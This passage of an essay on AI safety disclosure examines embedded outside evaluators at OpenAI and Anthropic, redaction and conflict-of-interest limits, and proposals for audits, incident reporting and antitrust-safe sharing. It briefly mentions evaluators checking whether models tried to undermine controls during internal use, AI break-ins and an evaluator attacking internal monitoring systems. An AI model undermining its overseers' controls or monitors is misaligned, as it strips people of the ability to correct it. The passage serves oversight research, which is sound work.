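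OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. This rule might discourage an engineer from sharing bad news about a manager. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

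#### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

The first published results show how much an evaluator may have to leave out, even with broad access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that rival developers could have used the confidential details to move faster.

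This is some of the clearest evidence that competition limits what the public learns about safety. An independent expert considered these facts important for judging risk, and Anthropic withheld them because rivals could use them. Some of the redactions may be justified, since publishing a method that speeds up one company's research could speed up a race among developers.

The redaction right was also broader than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported in Spanish that the company said in October it could remove information only in "narrow, predefined categories". Three weeks later, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, though the categories may apply only to later work.

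METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and readers can't judge which interpretation is better.

#### Apollo's complaint

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of failing to provide the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation as covering only part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). That scope would be too narrow to determine whether models had tried to undermine controls during internal use, one of the things Apollo is supposed to investigate.

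OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

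Such a report would still be useful if it listed what Apollo asked for and what OpenAI refused to share. If an evaluator says that the records exist and the company wouldn't share them, readers have a reason to suspect bad news. But the company may have withheld them to protect a trade secret, so that suspicion might be wrong.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to exclude a persistent critic.

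Evidence from another industry suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories. The results also may not carry over fully to AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than judging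 an AI model.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for compute and provides equipment and workspace. Declining payment removes the most obvious financial pressure, but an evaluator that wants access again still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

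METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, were unusually candid about OpenAI's influence on their report on the Hugging Face attack. They edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

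#### Other business ties

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its planned evaluators include Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

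Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. No similar law covers AI evaluators in general. Enron's case shows why Anthropic should publish the value of its other business with Accenture, though it doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient.

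Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. A rival's investment might make an evaluator harsher rather than more lenient, and OpenAI has reason to worry about what such an evaluator learns.

#### Too few people

Six people working for four months do two person-years of work. That may be enough to investigate a narrow question, but not to check everything a frontier developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

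Outside researchers had difficulty investigating the Hugging Face attack, even with on-site access at OpenAI. The company first offered them two days, and they ended up with six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only at the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had worse judgement than human researchers.

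Measures against leaks could worsen the shortage of experts. The companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder for trade secrets to reach a rival. But if evaluators could work with only one company, each developer would need its own experts. It would also be harder to compare developers' safeguards. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an organisation that knows both can notice when one has weaker safeguards. Under such a rule, nobody would be well placed to do this.

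#### What evaluators want

In September, evaluators published an open letter asking for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. METR published its own proposed conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and publication without long delays, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

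Anthropic's agreement meets more of these conditions than OpenAI's. If OpenAI treats METR as it treats Apollo, METR can't be sure of getting private interviews there. Both companies accept openness about redactions, perhaps because it harms them less than publishing the evidence would.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In both, an outsider sees confidential records over a long period. But an American bank must admit its examiners. Federal law lets them inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and regulators can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice or remove an executive. Anthropic could end its agreement, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

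Unlike bank examiners, outside evaluators can disagree with a company publicly. Examiners' reports are confidential, so customers normally don't find out that a regulator is worried about their bank. If METR publicly disagrees with Anthropic, it could embarrass the company into changing course, but only if customers, investors or politicians care.

Legal powers don't help much if officials are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. An AI regulator with resident examiners could make the same mistake, but it would at least have the authority to act.

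### What employees can report

Employees can tell outsiders things that no evaluator thought to ask about. They also take more risk than evaluators, because they can lose their jobs. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

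SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to an embedded evaluator such as Apollo. An engineer who speaks frankly to Apollo may therefore have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general, even though Apollo is more likely to understand the problem. Employees also can't report a danger they don't recognise, and people who have worked on a system for years may have stopped noticing its faults.

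#### The three dismissals at OpenAI

By mid-November, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. They said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

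OpenAI gives a different account of the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. The company describes the first agreements as a start and says it will build on them. According to NPR, OpenAI also has a process for evaluators to request statements about things they have heard informally.

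Korbak's role and the timing don't prove that OpenAI dismissed him for helping evaluators or wanting them to have more access. Internal messages about the decision would be much better evidence. But even if OpenAI dismissed him for unrelated reasons, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators. The company could reduce that fear by promising in writing not to punish staff for what they say in interviews with evaluators.

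### Proposals for more formal audits

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. He and 47 co-authors wrote its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to MINT Research, the paper proposes giving auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' systems and practices with agreed standards.

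One proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time examining particular systems. At the highest, they check a developer continuously and can detect problems even if the developer is trying to deceive them. OpenAI's pilots appear closer to the bottom of this scale because they are short and cover agreed subjects. METR's access at Anthropic is broader, but it is still far from the top because the team has six people and the company can ask them to leave.

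Labels like these could help customers compare companies. At present, a developer can announce that it has "independent evaluators" whether those evaluators can see its internal records or only get a few weeks with one model. But the highest level depends on methods and trained staff that mostly don't exist yet. A company might also pay for an easy audit at a low level and advertise only that it passed.

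AB 1405, one of two California bills on AI auditors introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law. The agency would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. Auditors would then have something to lose by writing a false report, which matters for the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. But enrolment wouldn't give auditors a right to see anything, so it would do more to prevent dishonest auditing than to reduce developers' secrecy.

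Under an early version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would give companies a strong reason to open their records voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A mistaken certificate could also make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. The arrangement would therefore depend on the attorney general being willing to withdraw approval from certifiers that were too lenient.

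## What would a disclosure regime that withstands competition look like?

A disclosure regime would probably withstand competition best if companies had to publish the facts that rivals can't use and send the rest to a regulator or an outside evaluator. Companies would also have to start disclosing before they release a model, because they have good reason to stay quiet while a rival is close behind. Existing laws and the main proposals each do part of this.

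Anyone designing a disclosure regime has to decide what triggers a duty to disclose, who receives each piece of information, how soon, who checks it, and what happens if a statement is false or missing. One bad choice can make the other rules ineffective. If developers had to report dangerous capabilities only at release, a company could use a model internally for a year without reporting anything, however large the fines.

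### When should a duty begin?

Release is the easiest disclosure trigger to enforce because everyone can see it, but by then the company may be hurrying to beat a rival. A large training run starts much earlier, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Internal use falls in between, but outsiders can't see it, and a company could claim that its staff were only testing the model. A report after an accident mainly helps to limit the damage and prevent the next one.

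A regime could use all four triggers and require different information at each. A developer would report its compute when a training run passes a threshold, its risk tests before staff start relying on the model, its safeguards before release, and any accident within days. It would also need a trigger for dangerous test results, because testers may find a dangerous capability before anyone uses the model for real work.

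Deadlines should depend on who needs the information. The owner of a hacked system needs to know within hours, while a researcher studying trends in compute can wait a year. Delaying disclosure also protects secrets with little downside. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators whether an internal model is a variant of a public one, and tell the public a little later.

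### Who should receive what?

The table shows one way to divide the information, with a reason for each choice.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A broad range, because an exact figure could help rivals | The exact figure, because legal duties depend on it | Computing records, to check the figure | Only the public range, to protect methods |
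| Risk tests | Main results and time spent, so that customers can compare models | Full results, including for unreleased models, so that it can warn others | The model and the tests, to repeat them | The type of danger and how to test for it, because their models may share it |
| Safeguards | What they cover and how often they fail, so that users can judge the risk | Details for the most dangerous capabilities, to judge whether they are adequate | Access to attack them, because descriptions can't show whether they work | Methods that work, because these could protect other models |
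| Internal use | The share of training changes that experts review, which reveals few secrets | Compute devoted to AI research, as a sign of automation | Logs and staff interviews, to check the company's summary | Nothing more than the public gets, to avoid speeding up a race |
| Accidents | Cause and harm, once publication is safe | Notice within days, because the harm may be spreading | Logs, to check the company's account | The failure and the fix, to prevent a repeat |

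If a model breaks into someone's system, the owner should hear about it before anyone listed in the table, except perhaps the regulator, and much sooner than Services Australia did.

Evaluators need access to working systems as well as documents. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator who only read a description of those systems would probably have missed the vulnerabilities.

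Somebody also has to check what companies remove from public reports. Anthropic published criticisms of its August 2026 risk report by its own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident when it could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A regulator could require companies to publish a less specific version whenever possible, and to explain what a rival or attacker could do with the missing details.

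### How do the main proposals compare?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. A report on an accident would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and compute.

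The regime would give shared information only to developers that contribute their own. Suppose a company loses 2 units of value by sharing what it knows and gains 5 from what others share. If it could receive without contributing, it would get 5 by staying silent and only 3 by sharing, so it wouldn't share. Under the reciprocity rule, it would get nothing by staying silent and 3 by sharing, so it would share. But a leading company that loses 2 and gains only 1 would still stay out. A voluntary scheme might therefore miss the company whose information matters most.

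Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a simpler system, in which large developers would publish a safety framework and a system card and certify their own compliance. By June 2026 the company thought that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) adds outside evaluation and a government power to block or deter dangerous models.

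*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* is by Stanford researchers who are more sceptical of disclosure. It covers only training data, but most of its recommendations would apply to safety information too.

| Choice | Kolt and colleagues | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Left open | Mainly release | Release, accidents and a regular schedule | Not specified |
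| Audience | Governments; some information for developers and experts | The public | The public; accident reports for government | Whoever can act on the information, including journalists and academics |
| Deadline | Left open | At release | 15 days for accidents; every six months for risk reports | Not specified |
| Check | Government, experts and possibly auditors | The company itself | An independent evaluator | An agency with enough staff |
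| Penalty | A forfeited deposit, or legal sanctions | Lying about compliance becomes illegal | Fines that rise with revenue; possible limits on models | Fines in proportion to the violation |

Companies have an interest in rules they can easily meet, and Kolt did his work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors also worked. But Anthropic's 2026 proposal is stricter than California's law in several ways. It would make companies report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. It would also cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it earns almost nothing. Its definition of a critical incident might still leave out break-ins like those of 2026.

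### When does disclosure change behaviour?

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies in different fields. They found that disclosure works when people use the information to make different choices and companies change in response. Many policies fail because people can't understand the information or don't see it when they are deciding.

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a well-known success. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release each year, and the government publishes each factory's figures. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, although the law didn't require cuts. The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day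 the first figures came out.

Other environmental laws also became stricter in those years, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the inventory. When Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared the reports with air monitor readings, some of the large reductions factories had claimed didn't show up. AI safety also has no unit as simple as pounds of a chemical. The nearest equivalent would be a set of tests that every developer has to run the same way.

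Early evidence that a disclosure rule works can be misleading. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and a well-known study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, and two colleagues found that the end of a salmonella outbreak could explain the fall.

#### Confidential reports in aviation

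In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach crews at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but they can't show how common a mistake is because people choose whether to file them.

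AI engineers could report near misses in the same way, to a body that can't punish them or their employer. But anonymity would be harder to protect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers might identify a developer from the tests it ran. A confidential system should supplement the duty to report serious accidents, as it does in aviation.

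### How can a company comply and change nothing?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* names three gaps between disclosure laws and their goals. Its main example is AB 2013, the California law on training-data disclosure that xAI is challenging in court.

The specification gap appears when a law requires information that can't serve the law's purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book learns almost nothing from a statement that the data may include copyrighted work. She would need a way to search the data for her book, and no current law requires developers to provide one.

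The enforcement gap appears when nobody makes companies comply or checks what they publish. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, and the general state law that would probably apply allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A full disclosure could help copyright holders sue for far more, so a developer might prefer to risk the penalty. Without checks, disclosures can also be inaccurate, as happened with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet American food agencies later gave up random checks.

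Even accurate information can leave an impact gap if readers have no better choice. If every good model was trained on copyrighted text, customers who object have no good alternative. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After a US law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, some food companies added sesame to more products because listing it was less risky than promising there was none.

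Researchers concluded that the AB 2013 filings from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train models. OpenAI's short document lists public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data as its data sources, which most readers could have guessed. Google published one brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave more detail than the other two.

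Competition helped make the law vague. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Opponents later argued that disclosure could hinder competition, and legislators allowed developers to give the amount of data as a general range. xAI still sued, but the judge criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The company has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

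The researchers recommend that legislators start with one clear goal and require only disclosures that serve it. They also want a standard form, a common website and a single agency in charge. For AI safety, a form could require developers to report how many days experts spent on a test and whether those experts had access to the model without its safeguards. A company could still lie, but it couldn't comply just by calling its testing "appropriate".

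### Can rivals share warnings legally?

US antitrust law restricts what competitors can tell each other, because companies can use shared information to keep prices high. American Action Forum gives the example of Agri Stats, which recently settled a Justice Department case alleging that its reports helped meat producers raise prices and reduce output.

Sharing a warning that a model can attack power grids is probably legal under antitrust law, since such a warning is very different from a list of meat prices. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly because the law is too unclear. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 it asked for comments on new ones, according to Arnold & Porter's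 *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. These concerns may be sincere, but they are also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to help its rivals. If Congress protected this kind of sharing from antitrust liability and companies still shared little, competition would be a more likely explanation than antitrust concerns.

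A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would give companies antitrust protection when they share information about six kinds of AI security risk. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. An article in Just Security, written by members of an organisation that advised the bill's sponsors, supports the bill and cites a precedent from cybersecurity. Regulators said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing, but according to the article, Congress still had to pass a law the next year to give companies enough certainty.

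A regulator could avoid much of the problem by collecting each developer's reports and passing on the warnings. Developers wouldn't need to talk to each other, and the regulator could remove anything about prices or launch dates. For less urgent information, ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recommends legal protection for sharing data that is combined, anonymous or old enough to be harmless.

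Joint delays are harder to allow. If two companies agree to hold back their models for safety testing, customers have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might also prevent a coordinated pause in AI development. The bill would protect joint delays if companies notified the Justice Department first. Notification matters because companies that already sell the best models might also want a delay to keep a newcomer out.

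### A dangerous discovery before a rival's launch

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival. Its testers find that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks without human help. The rival plans to launch its own model in two weeks and hasn't tested for this ability.

Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, the leader wouldn't have to disclose the discovery until it released the model. Under the 2026 proposal, the discovery isn't a critical incident because nothing has gone wrong yet. It could appear in the next six-monthly risk report only if that report covered the unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that such reports cover events only up to a month before publication. The wait could therefore be one to seven months, with a one-in-three chance of publication within three months. Kolt and colleagues would require the leader to report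 the discovery, but they don't say when.

A regime with a trigger for dangerous test results could work like this:

| Day | What happens | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers find the capability | The leader's staff |
| 2 | The leader reports the result and the test, and warns the makers of any vulnerable software | The regulator, an evaluator and the software makers |
| 5 | The evaluator confirms the result, and the regulator asks every developer near a launch to run the test | The rival learns of the danger but not who found it |
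| 12 | The rival reports its own result | The regulator |
| 14 | The rival is due to launch | The public sees the result in the system card if the launch goes ahead |
| 90 at the latest | The leader describes the danger in general terms, even if it hasn't released the model | The public |

If the rival's model lacks the capability, the rival launches on time and has lost only a few days of work. If the model has the capability, the rival should add safeguards first. But a pure disclosure law would let the rival launch without them, as long as it reported the result honestly. To stop the launch, a regulator would need a power like the one in Anthropic's 2026 proposal.

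A disclosure regime can prevent a dangerous launch only if several steps all succeed. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance the leader tests properly, a 90% chance it reports on time, a 90% chance the evaluator confirms the result quickly, an 80% chance the rival runs the test honestly, and a 70% chance the rival delays a dangerous launch. If these are independent, the regime prevents the launch only 36% of the time. Replacing the rival's voluntary delay with a reliable power to block the launch would raise this only to 52%, because one strong rule can't make up for weakness elsewhere.

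The leader might avoid testing for dangers it would have to report. Mandatory tests would make this harder, at least for dangers someone has anticipated. The leader might also exaggerate a result to delay its rival, so the evaluator needs to repeat the test before the regulator warns anyone.

The warning could also intensify the race, because the rival would probably guess who had sent it and learn that the capability was achievable. The regulator can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by describing the test without revealing how well the leader's model did.

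The regime would also do little about a developer in a country that doesn't take part. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a criminal might soon be able to download one with the same ability. Hospitals and software makers would need to repair their systems in those months, and the warning on day 2 would give them the most time.
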